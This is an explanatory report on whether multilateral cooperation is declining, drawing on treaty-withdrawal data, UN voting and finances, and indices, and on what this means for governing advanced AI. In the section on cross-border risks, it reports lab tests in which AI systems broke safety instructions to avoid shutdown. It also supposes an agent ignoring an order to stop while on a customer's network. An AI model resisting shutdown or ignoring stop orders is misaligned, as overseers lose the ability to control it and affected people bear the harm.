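# The Decline of Multilateral Cooperation on Technology and Its Consequences for Governing AI

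## What multilateral cooperation is, and why advanced AI may need it

Multilateral cooperation is the coordination of policy among three or more states under general principles that apply to all of them. Since 1945 governments have used it to lower tariffs, track epidemics, allocate radio frequencies and inspect nuclear plants. They have worked mostly through formal intergovernmental organisations such as the United Nations (UN), the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the World Health Organization, meaning bodies with at least three member states, a founding treaty and their own secretariat. Many observers now think that this approach is in decline and that governments put national sovereignty first. Meanwhile, advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and their expected successors, has progressed rapidly. Some of the dangers of these systems cross borders,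 so the state of multilateral cooperation matters for AI. How much it matters depends on which dangers require more than one government to address them, and on how many governments have the means to build such systems.

### The definition and four test cases

The usual definition of multilateralism, from the political scientist John Gerard Ruggie, is the coordination of relations among three or more states under general principles that "specify appropriate conduct for a class of actions". *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) adopts this wording for AI. In *Multilateralism* (1992), Ruggie credited multilateral norms and institutions with helping to steady international affairs after the Soviet collapse.

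The "class of actions" is harder to understand than the requirement of three states. It means that a multilateral rule sets how a state must act whenever a certain kind of situation arises, whoever the other party is and whatever would suit the state at the time. For example, a WTO member that lowers its tariff on steel for one member must lower it for every member, with some exceptions such as free-trade areas. A government that negotiates separate steel terms with each of thirty neighbours has thirty bilateral agreements and no multilateral one. Kahler's *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* recounts that the United States promoted general rules after 1945 partly because bilateral and discriminatory deals seemed to strengthen the powerful against the weak and make conflict more likely. Joining the new institutions always placed some demands on states, but these were fairly light.

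A bilateral agreement is between two states. A small-group arrangement, also called minilateral or plurilateral, is cooperation among a chosen set of states rather than in a forum open to all. An arrangement can be both multilateral and small-group, because "multilateral" refers to the number of parties and the kind of rule, while "small-group" refers to who may join. A worldwide body is a multilateral body that any state may join.

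The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a UN treaty, is fully multilateral. Any state may join it, and every party accepts the same ban on making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons.

The G7, a club of seven rich democracies in which the European Union also takes part, is harder to classify. It has enough members to count as multilateral, and they adopt common texts. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that they agreed on nine declarations at Évian in June 2026. But a state cannot join by accepting the rules. France, as host, chose the guests, including India, Kenya and Brazil, and also invited the heads of several AI companies. The G7 is therefore a small-group arrangement that sometimes works multilaterally.

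New START, the arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. This rule was as even-handed as any in a UN treaty, but the agreement was bilateral because it had only two parties, and it placed no limits on China or France.

Voluntary declarations open to all states are the hardest to classify. In 2023, the United States launched one on the responsible military use of AI and invited other states to endorse it. Every endorsing state subscribes to the same principles, so the declaration counts as multilateral under Ruggie's wording, which does not require legal force, but a state that ignores it breaks no law. Openness is also a matter of degree. Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, rests on a nonbinding declaration too, and it grew to 24 signatories when ten partners joined in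 June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. However fast it grows, it is closer to a small-group arrangement because one government leads it and its purpose is to secure supplies among partners.

### Three meanings of decline

People who say multilateralism is in decline may mean that multilateral organisations have fewer members or less money. They may instead mean that these organisations produce less, or that members comply less with what they produce. Or they may mean that governments are less willing to accept binding rules.

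Examples from Kahler's *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century* (2026) show why the difference between output and willingness matters. The failure of the WTO's Doha round of trade talks and the long negotiations over a pandemic treaty are problems of output, which can occur even when every state wants an agreement. Kahler attributes them largely to consensus decision-making in very large forums. Many governments insist on large forums because they do not want a few powerful states to decide for them. The problem is a loss of willingness when, as Kahler says of nationalist leaders in the major powers, leaders regard multilateral institutions as constraints on national power rather than a way to amplify it.

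The three can also change independently. A state can keep its seat, pay its dues and ignore the rulings, and an organisation can lose a large contributor and go on making rules. When the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, all 193 member states could take part. But the meeting was for discussion, so attendance is weak evidence of which rules any of those states would accept as binding.

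Kahler points out that major powers disregarded global institutions and norms well before the last decade, so there is no earlier period of general obedience to use as a baseline. The following sections separately measure membership and money, output and compliance, and willingness to accept binding rules.

### Which AI risks cross borders

Advanced AI could cause large harms across borders through misuse for cyber or biological attacks, loss of human control, or conflict between states. The problem resembles pollution. A government that imposes strict safety rules on its own companies bears the cost while people abroad receive part of the benefit, and one that neglects safety leaves other countries to suffer part of the damage. Each government therefore has reason to do less than would be best for all of them together, and the fear of falling behind a competitor makes this worse. The United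 Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which a panel of 40 independent scientists and other experts wrote for the UN's member states, contains a similar argument that coordinated action on shared standards could avoid a race to the bottom among companies and countries.

The clearest example of misuse comes from software. In the spring of 2026, an AI model under test found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program used all over the world. Automated testing tools had run the faulty code five million times without detecting the flaw. Defenders were using the model, and developers have limited access to models of this kind. But an attacker could use the same ability, and because so many countries run the same program, a flaw found in one country can be used to attack the others. Restrictions by one government or company also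 become much less effective once a comparable model is released with open weights, because anyone can download and run the file of numerical parameters, and nobody can recall it. The evidence on biological attacks is less settled. The United Nations panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but says the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

On loss of control, the panel cites laboratory tests in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also sees growing evidence that AI agents, which can plan and act towards a goal with the tools at their disposal, violate instructions. It finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Such a failure can cross borders. Suppose a company in one country runs an agent on rented machines in a second, and the agent ignores an order to stop while working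 on a customer's network in a third. The first country has legal power over the company, the second can switch off the machines, and the third's citizens suffer the damage. None of the three can deal with the incident quickly without the others.

The panel offers no example of conflict between states, because the General Assembly limited its work to the non-military domain. In a hypothetical case, one government learns that a rival's newest system can find weaknesses in its power grid faster than its engineers can repair them. Fearing that the rival's lead will become permanent, it sabotages the data centre where the system runs. The rival takes the sabotage as the start of a war. The danger came from what each side believed about the other, so only some form of communication or agreement between them, rather than better safety rules at home, could have reduced it.

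States can make much of their AI policy without foreign partners. A state can decide whether pupils may use chatbots in school, which diagnostic tools its hospitals may buy, how its police may use face recognition and who pays when an AI product injures someone. Effects on jobs also seem to depend heavily on national conditions. Young American workers in occupations exposed to AI have fared worse, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. A state can even reduce some cross-border risks alone, for instance by repairing the software of its own power stations.

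According to the panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the skills to evaluate the leading models. A small state may therefore have full legal authority to ban a foreign model from its market but no way to find out whether it should.

### Who has the computing power

Training advanced AI takes very large clusters of specialised chips, which few countries have. The United Nations panel reported in July 2026 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%.

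These shares are approximate. They come from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which searched public sources for systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine of their time. It found about 500, which are not necessarily the world's 500 largest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its data, which end in March 2025, cover 10–20% of world capacity, but considers the distribution broadly representative. China's share may be too low. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in a later version of the data as a lower bound because so much of the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. The shares also measure where the machines are, not who uses them, and customers abroad can rent many of them over the internet.

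The research group Epoch AI has since made two counts by other methods. Its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to trace chips to the countries where they end up, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) sorts them by owner.

| What the count measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Location of about 500 known systems, to March 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Country where AI computing power has ended up since 2022 | 72% | about 10%, including Chinese-made chips |
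| Ownership at the end of 2025 | over 70% for five companies alone | just over 5% |

The count by owner leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. China's true share is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three. The United States clearly leads on every count, but its lead in finished models is much smaller. The panel shows 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else.

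Given these figures, it is unclear whether controlling advanced AI requires worldwide bodies. If two countries have about nine-tenths of the largest machines, their governments could in principle regulate most training of advanced systems without waiting for 191 others. The deadlock that Kahler describes in large forums is a reason to prefer a small group. The supply chain is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes, and it depends on lithography machines from a single European supplier, ASML. A few governments acting together could therefore decide who gets chips.

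However, a country's share of computing power measures its ability to build advanced AI, not who can misuse the technology or who will be harmed. Anyone with an internet connection can reach a model on a rented server, and an open-weight model can run in a country with no large cluster of its own. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, and Pilz and colleagues warn that national shares could change dramatically. They also found that companies' share of the computing power in their dataset rose from 40% to 80% over those years, so an agreement between governments would have to reach private firms through domestic law. The parties would also have to find the machines, and a dataset that captures at most a fifth of world capacity is good enough for estimating shares but not for checking compliance with a treaty.

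Another objection is that a narrow agreement would be unfair. The panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. If the United States and China wrote the rules for themselves, those countries would bear the consequences without having a say. This is a strong reason to want wider participation, but it does not show that a narrow agreement would fail to reduce the risk.

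The states that need to cooperate may well differ from one risk to another. Limiting the largest training runs would require cooperation from the United States, China and a few suppliers of chips and machinery. Pursuing a runaway agent across several jurisdictions, or criminals who use a downloaded model, would require many more states to cooperate, but not necessarily in one organisation.

Three positions are worth testing against the evidence. The first is that multilateral cooperation is declining and that coordination on AI will suffer as a result. Natorski records how common the belief in decline has become. If that belief is right, membership, compliance and willingness to accept binding rules should all be falling, with nothing replacing what is lost. The second position is that cooperation is changing form. Kahler expects any new order to come from middle powers, regional institutions,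 or networks of officials, companies and non-governmental organisations. If so, as the old organisations weaken, new arrangements should appear that constrain states about as much. The third position is that worldwide bodies were never likely to be the way to manage advanced AI, because so few states can build it. Even many withdrawals from those bodies would then have little effect on AI risk, which would depend mainly on what the United States and China are prepared to agree.

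## Counts of withdrawals, votes and money in international organisations

If multilateral cooperation is in decline, one would expect states to be leaving international organisations. Political scientists have counted these departures back to 1914. Other researchers have counted the organisations that closed, the votes states cast at the UN and the dues they failed to pay. These counts conflict on whether cooperation is declining, and the United States accounts for much of the recent change in them.

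### How often states leave

There is no central register of who belongs to which international organisation, and each body announces changes in its own way. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) describes a dataset that was therefore built mainly from news reports found through the database Factiva, with gaps filled from the organisations' archives and other sources. It covers 198 countries and 534 organisations, all of them formal and intergovernmental, and records 488 exits between 1914 and 2022. Of these, 387 were withdrawals and 101 were suspensions by the other members, mostly after a coup or some other retreat from democracy.

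That comes to about 3.6 withdrawals a year worldwide, and in an average year about one country in fifty withdrew from an organisation. In an article for Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas add that 127 countries have withdrawn from at least one organisation, but only 90 of the 534 organisations have ever lost a member this way.

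The yearly number of withdrawals has not risen over the past 10 to 15 years, even in a version of the series that runs to 2026. And because organisations and memberships have multiplied, the chance that any one membership ends in a given year has fallen. For example, if states gave up four memberships a year when they held 2,000, and still give up four when they hold 8,000, each membership is now a quarter as likely to end. Missed cases from earlier decades cannot explain the lack of a rise. The method may have missed some, since news databases hold less from the early twentieth century and small technical bodies seldom make the news, but that would make withdrawals appear to rise over time.

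Withdrawals have also come in waves that the average does not show. Between 1935 and 1940 the Axis powers and several other European and Latin American countries left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization. The League did not survive this wave. From 1949 to 1952 the Soviet Union and seven other East European countries left bodies such as the World Health Organization, which survived. Another peak followed the Iranian revolution in 1979. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas connect these peaks with geopolitical upheaval.

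About half of the states that withdrew later returned to the same organisation. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN body for education, science and culture, twice and returned both times, the first time after about twenty years. In 2025 it announced a third withdrawal, which takes effect on 31 December 2026. Such returns are less reassuring for AI than they may be for education or timber, because even a five-year absence by a leading AI developer would span several generations of the technology.

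Threats to leave contribute to the impression that more states are leaving international organisations. By some calculations, states do not carry out about 90% of these threats. In 2018, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. He obtained lower costs for American post and cancelled the withdrawal before the notice period ended. This fits the researchers' explanation that withdrawal is usually a state's last move in a negotiation, made despite the harm to itself. States are more likely to withdraw when their preferences have diverged from those of other members, or when their power is declining and they expect to have less bargaining strength later.

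Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas did not find that nationalist and populist governments leave international organisations more often than others, or that organisations with more authority over their members lose more of them. Both patterns would be expected if governments were withdrawing because they now put sovereignty first. Populist leaders do complain about these organisations more. The researchers accept that nationalism has mattered in individual cases, and their results are averages over a century, which are a weak guide to what one very powerful government will do next.

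The count has two further weaknesses as a measure of decline. It gives every withdrawal the same weight, so the United States leaving the World Health Organization counts the same as Canada leaving the International Exhibitions Bureau in the early 2010s to save money. It also leaves out states that obstruct an organisation while remaining members, as the United States has done in the WTO by blocking the appointment of judges to its appeals body.

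### The American list of 66 bodies

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 bodies that he judged contrary to the country's interests. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 31 bodies within the UN and 35 outside it. Most of the 66 are not organisations of the kind in the dataset, but at the dataset's average rate, all countries together would take more than 18 years to make that many withdrawals.

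According to the Good Authority article, only six of the 66 bodies are formal intergovernmental organisations, with a founding treaty and their own secretariat. The others are of several kinds, and withdrawal means something different for each kind.

| Kind of body | Examples from the list | What withdrawal involves |
|---|---|---|
| Formal intergovernmental organisation | International Tropical Timber Organization; International Lead and Zinc Study Group; Colombo Plan Council | Ending a membership that rests on a treaty |
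| Office or commission of the UN | Department of Economic and Social Affairs; Economic Commission for Africa | Ceasing to take part or to pay, while remaining a member of the UN |
| UN body without member states | UN University; UN System Chief Executives Board | Ending any support, since there is no membership to give up |
| Treaty | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | Leaving the treaty |
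| Coalition or forum | Freedom Online Coalition; Global Counterterrorism Forum | Ceasing to attend |

The memorandum defines withdrawal from the UN bodies as ceasing to take part or to pay, as far as the law permits. The total could arguably be slightly above six, because several of the energy and environment bodies on the list also have member states and a permanent staff. It would still be small compared with the roughly 90 formal organisations to which the United States belongs.

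Yet six withdrawals would be unprecedented. The United States had left 18 formal organisations in its history, beginning with a council on marine research in 1919, and never more than two in one year. If all six withdrawals take effect, the United States will have left more organisations through a single order than all countries together leave in an average year. The list does not include the World Health Organization or UNESCO, which the government had already announced it would leave and which would bring the total to eight.

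Some of the six withdrawals may never happen. Most organisations require six months to a year of notice, during which a government can change its mind, as the United States did with the Universal Postal Union. The list could also grow, because according to the memorandum, the review behind it is still going on.

Counting only the formal organisations excludes the climate convention, a treaty that almost every state has joined and probably the most important item on the list, but includes a study group on lead and zinc. The United States is ending fewer than 66 memberships, but it has stopped supporting more fields of cooperation than the figure of six suggests.

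Few of the 66 deal mainly with technology. The clearest cases are the Freedom Online Coalition, in which governments promote human rights on the internet, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries defend against cyberattacks. The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats works partly on cyberattacks and disinformation. The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine was founded to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. Several others are energy bodies, such as the International Renewable Energy Agency and the International Solar Alliance. Two of the UN entries also matter for technology, though less obviously. The Department of Economic and Social Affairs houses the staff of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, and the UN Conference on Trade and Development houses the staff of the UN's commission on science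 and technology.

None of these bodies sets binding technical rules or inspects anything. The organisations that do are not on the list, including the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the use of radio frequencies, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The United States is also staying in the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call this an à la carte approach, in which the government leaves smaller bodies where it has little influence and stays in the powerful ones. If they are right, there is little reason to expect the United States to accept a new worldwide body for AI unless it thinks it could steer that body.

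### Organisations that close

Member states can also let an organisation die without withdrawing from it. *Death of International Organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) covers 561 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815, of which 218, or 39%, had ceased to exist. Closure is therefore normal, and a few more closures in the coming years would not by themselves show that the system is failing, especially if states kept founding new organisations.

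*Are International Organisations in Decline?* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2023) distinguishes absolute decline from relative decline. An organisation declines in absolute terms when it has fewer members, less money or weaker powers than before, and in relative terms when it falls behind something else, such as other organisations or the size of its task. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If an agency keeps a staff of 500 while the industry it watches triples in size, it has not declined in absolute terms, but each official has three times as much to watch. Relative decline is harder to avoid for institutions that govern AI, because the technology develops so quickly, and it could happen without the loss of any members. Counts of withdrawals and closures mostly measure absolute decline.

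### Who moved in the UN votes

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. Most of the Assembly's resolutions are not binding, but the votes are the fullest record of states' positions, because nearly every state votes on the same texts every year. In February 2026 two analyses of this record reached opposite conclusions.

*Mapping the New Geopolitical Axis* (2026), by the polling and research company Focaldata, concludes that the world's centre of gravity is shifting from the United States towards China, mainly because Europe has moved away from the United States under President Trump. Focaldata calculated how closely each country's votes from 1992 to 2025 correlate with those of the two powers, giving some votes more weight than others. It then placed each country on a scale from −1 (full alignment with the United States) to +1 (full alignment with China). It counts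 countries below −0.3 as aligned with the United States, those above 0.3 as aligned with China, and the rest as neutral. Its world average gives richer countries more weight, so a shift in Europe moves the average a long way.

Le Grand Continent's *Tous les pays européens se sont éloignés des positions défendues* (2026) reports that an average of 46 countries were strongly aligned with the United States on this scale under Presidents Obama and Biden, compared with seven under President Trump. In 2025, only Israel and Argentina were strongly aligned. Every European country voted with the United States less often than in 2024, and with China more often.

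The political scientist Erik Voeten, who maintains a widely used database of UN votes, accepts the figures but not the conclusion. His reply in Good Authority, *The world isn't moving away from the U.S* (2026), rests on the point that a fall in the agreement rate between two countries does not show which of them changed its votes. Suppose France and the United States agree on 80 of 100 resolutions. The next year the same resolutions come up again, France votes as before, and the United States switches its vote on 12 of those 80. They now agree on only 68, so France appears to have moved away from the United States.

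The General Assembly votes on many of the same resolutions year after year, so Voeten identified which countries had changed position by comparing their votes on resolutions whose text had stayed the same. In 2025 the United States switched its vote on 12 such resolutions, more than in any previous year. During Trump's first term it had switched on four in 2018 and three in 2019, and the Biden administration later reversed five of these seven. Argentina under President Milei also stood out for its switches in 2025. By contrast, 104 countries, including the main American allies, switched no votes on repeated resolutions, and most others switched on one or two.

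Voeten then uses the repeated resolutions in a statistical model that estimates each country's position in each year, much as political scientists place members of the US Congress on a scale from liberal to conservative. Resolutions that come back unchanged provide a fixed point for measuring movement. In the model, the United States moves very far in 2025, with Israel and Argentina nearest to it, while most other countries stay about where they were. The direction of the US move is clear, but its size is less certain because the country's voting record is so unusual that it pulls the model's estimate towards a point far outside the normal range.

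Voeten's method is suited to showing which countries moved, because it compares each country with its own past. Focaldata's scale compares each country with two powers, one of which changed its own votes. The company's totals also fit his account. It counted 73 states aligned with China under Trump, against 87 under Obama and Biden, and that number should have risen if states were moving towards China. Many states left the American end of the scale without reaching the Chinese end. In the same paper, Focaldata reports that only 4% of British and 7% of French respondents would choose alignment with China over the European Union or the United States.

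Europeans voted with China more often in 2025, although their positions may not have changed. If the United States demands a vote on a text that used to pass without one, Europe and China may both vote in favour, which raises their recorded agreement. New resolutions can have a similar effect, and Voeten's count of switches on repeated resolutions does not cover them.

Focaldata is still right that fewer countries now vote like the United States, whoever changed position. This matters for diplomacy because the United States would find it harder to assemble a majority for a text on AI or anything else. The 12 switches concerned mainly arms control, development aid and human rights. The texts that the United States opposed included one on the eradication of rural poverty, which it rejected because of what it called "problematic language". This is evidence that the United States has become less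 willing to endorse general principles, even ones without legal force, but not that the other 192 governments have.

### Unpaid dues at the UN

A state can stop paying the UN while keeping its seat. The UN's regular budget pays for its staff, meetings and political work, and a separate budget pays for peacekeeping. Each member's contribution depends largely on the size of its economy. Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which summarises a US Congressional Research Service report, puts the United States' share of the regular budget at 22%, China's at 20% and Japan's at 6.9%.

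Unpaid contributions to this budget doubled in one year. Members owed $760 million at the end of 2024, according to UN News' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025), and a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres gave the second figure in a letter to member states, where he warned of "imminent financial collapse" and said that cash could run out by July, as CTV News' *Guterres warns of UN's imminent financial collapse* reported. By the start of December 2025, 145 of the 193 members had paid their dues for the year in full.

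The UN responded by cutting its budget and staff. Guterres had proposed to cut resources by 15% and staff by nearly 19%. The General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than the year before, and the UN eliminated some 2,900 posts on 1 January. In July the Assembly approved a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, 10% less than the previous one. These figures come from *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), an article for the website Foreign Policy in Focus. In October Guterres proposed cutting the regular budget for 2027 by a further $40.8 million, or 1.2%, and eliminating or downgrading more posts, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

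Smaller budgets did not solve the problem, because the UN was short of cash. An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. If members paid only $80 million of a $100 million budget, for example, the UN had to leave $20 million unspent. The rule required it to treat that $20 million as a saving and credit it against members' future dues, including those of members that had not paid. The UN was therefore returning money it had never received, and it began the next year with even less.

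Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) reports that the General Assembly changed this rule on 30 June 2026. For a four-year trial period, the UN will return only unspent money that it holds. In Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said that the UN would otherwise have had to return $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027. He said that the change would not solve the cash shortage, and that there was still no cash to run the regular budget beyond August unless more contributions arrived.

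The United States is the United Nations' largest debtor. On 30 September 2026 it owed $4.26 billion, made up of $1.31 billion for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. It is charged 22% of the regular budget, so its arrears there equal about 20 months of dues. Members together owed more than $6.5 billion that month, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026), so the American share was roughly two-thirds.

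Some of this debt predates the present administration. In 1994 Congress limited the American contribution to peacekeeping to 25% of the total, while the UN currently sets it at 26.15%, and the unpaid difference has accumulated under presidents of both parties. Since 2025 the administration has also delayed or stopped payments to the regular budget and to some UN bodies. But The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* reported that a document sent to Congress in August 2026 showed the administration intended to pay $725 million towards the debt, which would cover about a sixth of what it owed at the end of September.

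The UN's absolute decline is clearest and fastest in its finances. The organisation has become poorer, but its dependence on its largest contributors is not new. Since 1945 it has relied on them so heavily that one of them can cause a crisis even when three-quarters of the members pay in full. The agreement on the accounting rule shows that members can still change an arrangement that had stood for 75 years when the organisation might otherwise run out of money.

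### The Global Cooperation Barometer

The World Economic Forum, which organises the annual meeting of political and business leaders at Davos, and the consulting firm McKinsey publish an index that tries to measure all of this at once. *The Global Cooperation Barometer 2026* (2026), published in January, finds that the overall level of international cooperation has hardly changed. The index has 41 metrics in five groups: trade and capital, innovation and technology, climate and natural capital, health, and peace and security. It sets each metric's 2020 value to 1 and expresses the other years from 2012 to 2024 relative to that value. Where more of something is bad, such as deaths in war, it reverses the scale. Within each group, some metrics are supposed to measure cooperative action and others its outcomes. The group's score is the average of the two kinds, and the overall score is the plain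 average of the five groups.

The average stayed level because large changes cancelled out. Peace and security fell sharply, with its metrics below pre-pandemic levels. Innovation and technology rose by about 3% in 2024, and climate also rose. Trade and health stayed roughly flat. Since the groups have equal weight, growth in computer services trade can offset a decline in peacekeeping.

The metrics most closely tied to worldwide institutions did worst. By the end of 2024, peacekeeping activity, Security Council resolutions and aid for health had each fallen by more than 20% since 2019. The barometer divides the numbers of peacekeeping operations and resolutions by the number of conflicts. Resolutions themselves fell only from 50 in 2023 to 46 in 2024, but the number of conflicts rose. The absolute number of personnel deployed in multilateral peace operations also fell, by more than 40% between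 2015 and 2024.

The Forum concludes that cooperation is changing form, as smaller groups of like-minded countries take over from worldwide bodies. One of its examples is a partnership on investment and trade that 14 smaller economies launched in September 2025. There is less evidence for this conclusion than for the decline of the worldwide metrics, because none of the 41 metrics counts small-group arrangements. The Forum infers their importance from the growth of flows in which such groups could play a part, and supports the inference with examples. It also gives examples of continuing worldwide cooperation. States adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, and in October 65 of them gathered in Viet Nam for the signing of a UN convention against cybercrime, though the United States is not a party to either.

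For AI the technology group seems the most relevant, and its rise the most encouraging sign. It has nine metrics. Six measure cross-border activity:

- data flows across borders as a share of internet traffic
- trade in computer services
- trade in computer goods and components
- patent applications filed abroad
- research paid for from abroad
- students at foreign universities

The other three are outcomes: the number of people who use the internet, productivity growth, and the price of a lithium-ion battery, on a reversed scale. Some of the 2024 values are estimates. For instance, the Forum had no figure for foreign-funded research that year and assumed that it had not changed.

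None of the nine indicators tracks a shared standard, an inspection or a limit that states have agreed to observe. The Forum leaves out commitments "on paper" because it wants evidence of cooperation that has taken place. This is sensible for trade, since trade agreements are usually meant to increase trade. But many agreements on dangerous technologies are meant to prevent something, and when they succeed there is no flow of goods or data to count.

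Several of the metrics can rise because states are competing. Announced foreign investment in new data centres reached an estimated $370 billion in 2025, up from about $190 billion in 2024, and the Forum attributes the increase to the race for AI. It expects these projects to increase trade in chips and other equipment, which would raise the technology score further. The index would therefore record growing cooperation if two rival governments were each buying chips from the same foreign suppliers as quickly as they could.

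In September 2025 the Forum surveyed 171 current and former members of its expert councils, and 87% said that cooperation on technology had become worse since 2024, the most pessimistic result for any of the five groups. The survey differs from the index but does not strictly contradict it. The index ends in 2024, before most of the American withdrawals and vote switches, and the experts may have had export controls in mind, which the index captures only through their effect on trade. If the United States and China agreed to stop selling advanced chips to any data centre that refused inspection, trade in computer goods would probably fall, and the index would record the agreement as a loss of cooperation.

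## Studies of what happens after a state withdraws

When a state withdraws from an organisation or treaty, that organisation or treaty may fail, and other governments may become less willing to make agreements with the state. Researchers have measured both effects and found that most organisations survive, but the departing state loses some cooperation from its former partners. For governing AI, this loss of cooperation matters more than the damage to the organisation or treaty.

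### How former partners respond

Suppose a country leaves a fisheries treaty. In the five years before the exit, the remaining members ratified an average of ten other treaties each to which that country belonged. In the five years after, the average fell to seven. States could have been ratifying fewer treaties of every kind, so a researcher looks at similar countries that never joined the fisheries treaty and finds that their average fell from nine to eight. The researcher therefore attributes one of the three lost ratifications to the general slowdown and the other two to the exit.

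Political scientists call this a difference-in-differences design because it subtracts one group's change from another's. It assumes that without the exit both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but the assumption is more believable if the two groups were changing in parallel before the exit.

In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt applied this design to 2,579 multilateral treaties in the UN's public register from 1945 to 2010. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times and left them 1,430 times. Many departures were coordinated, as when Warsaw Pact members dissolved the alliance together in 1991. In 572 cases, a state left while the others remained bound. Schmidt focused on the 222 that were the first such exit from their treaty, because one exit makes others more likely. He then counted how many of the departing state's existing treaties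 the remaining members ratified each year. He compared them with non-members that resembled the remaining members in trade, power, level of democracy and past cooperation with the departing state.

Over the seven years starting with the exit, members ratified 7.9% fewer of these treaties relative to non-members. The gap was 5.3% after one year and reached 9.8% after four. For an average treaty with 25 members, this means 29 fewer ratifications than the expected 368.

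Schmidt tested whether exits were only a symptom of worsening relations, in which case cooperation should have fallen before them. He pretended that each exit had happened two years earlier, and in the main analysis found no such fall. Non-members did not change their behaviour after an exit, which suggests that leaving a treaty does not give a state a general reputation for unreliability. Schmidt's explanation is that states learn mostly from their direct dealings with one another. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, Iran's president said that the exit had destroyed mutual trust. Japan, which was not a party, said only that it would be discouraging if the agreement became difficult to continue.

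The effect was larger when the departing state was a major power, when the treaty had at least 20 members, and when it was the charter of an international organisation. The American exit from the World Health Organization, which took effect in January 2026, meets all three conditions, so the average may understate its consequences. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation in other fields. This spillover was weaker for environmental and human rights treaties, and some of it seems to have begun before the exit.

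Schmidt's measure treats all ratifications alike, whatever the treaty is about. It also misses states that stop complying without formally leaving, and it excludes bilateral agreements because the register seldom shows which side ended them. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) cites Bakaki and Böhmelt's finding that a state that leaves an economic organisation is less likely to make a bilateral trade agreement in the following year.

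Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so Schmidt added a case study of one. In March 1966 France left the treaty under which NATO members stationed forces on each other's territory, and the alliance had to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels. President de Gaulle had signalled his intentions for years, and President Johnson ordered American officials to avoid reprisals, but they were still angry. Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked de Gaulle whether the order for American troops to leave included the dead in military cemeteries. Senior American officials then pressed West Germany to offer France unacceptable terms for keeping French troops on German soil. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador said his government would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France.

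From 1966, NATO members joined fewer treaties with France relative to other states, but their ratifications had recovered by 1972, two years after de Gaulle's death. Many officials had seen the policy as his own and expected to wait him out. In Schmidt's wider data, however, the loss of cooperation was about the same whether or not the departing state changed its leader within six years, so a change of American president might not bring a similar recovery.

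### Faster reform in one treaty, slower reform in others

A second study, *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* (Schmidt, 2024), tracks treaties instead of states. After a withdrawal, the remaining members reform that treaty more often than they otherwise would. But states adopt fewer reforms in similar treaties with comparable memberships, and this decrease is larger than the increase.

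Both results can be true because the departing state leaves only one of the negotiations. In the treaty it has left, the remaining members must adapt rules that assumed its participation, and it can no longer block changes, as it may have done before. In the other treaties, it still negotiates with many of the same governments, which now trust it less. Suppose that the exit from the fisheries treaty leads to two extra amendments there, while ten related treaties each adopt 0.3 fewer on average. Those ten treaties adopt three fewer amendments in total, so the net effect across all eleven is a loss of one.

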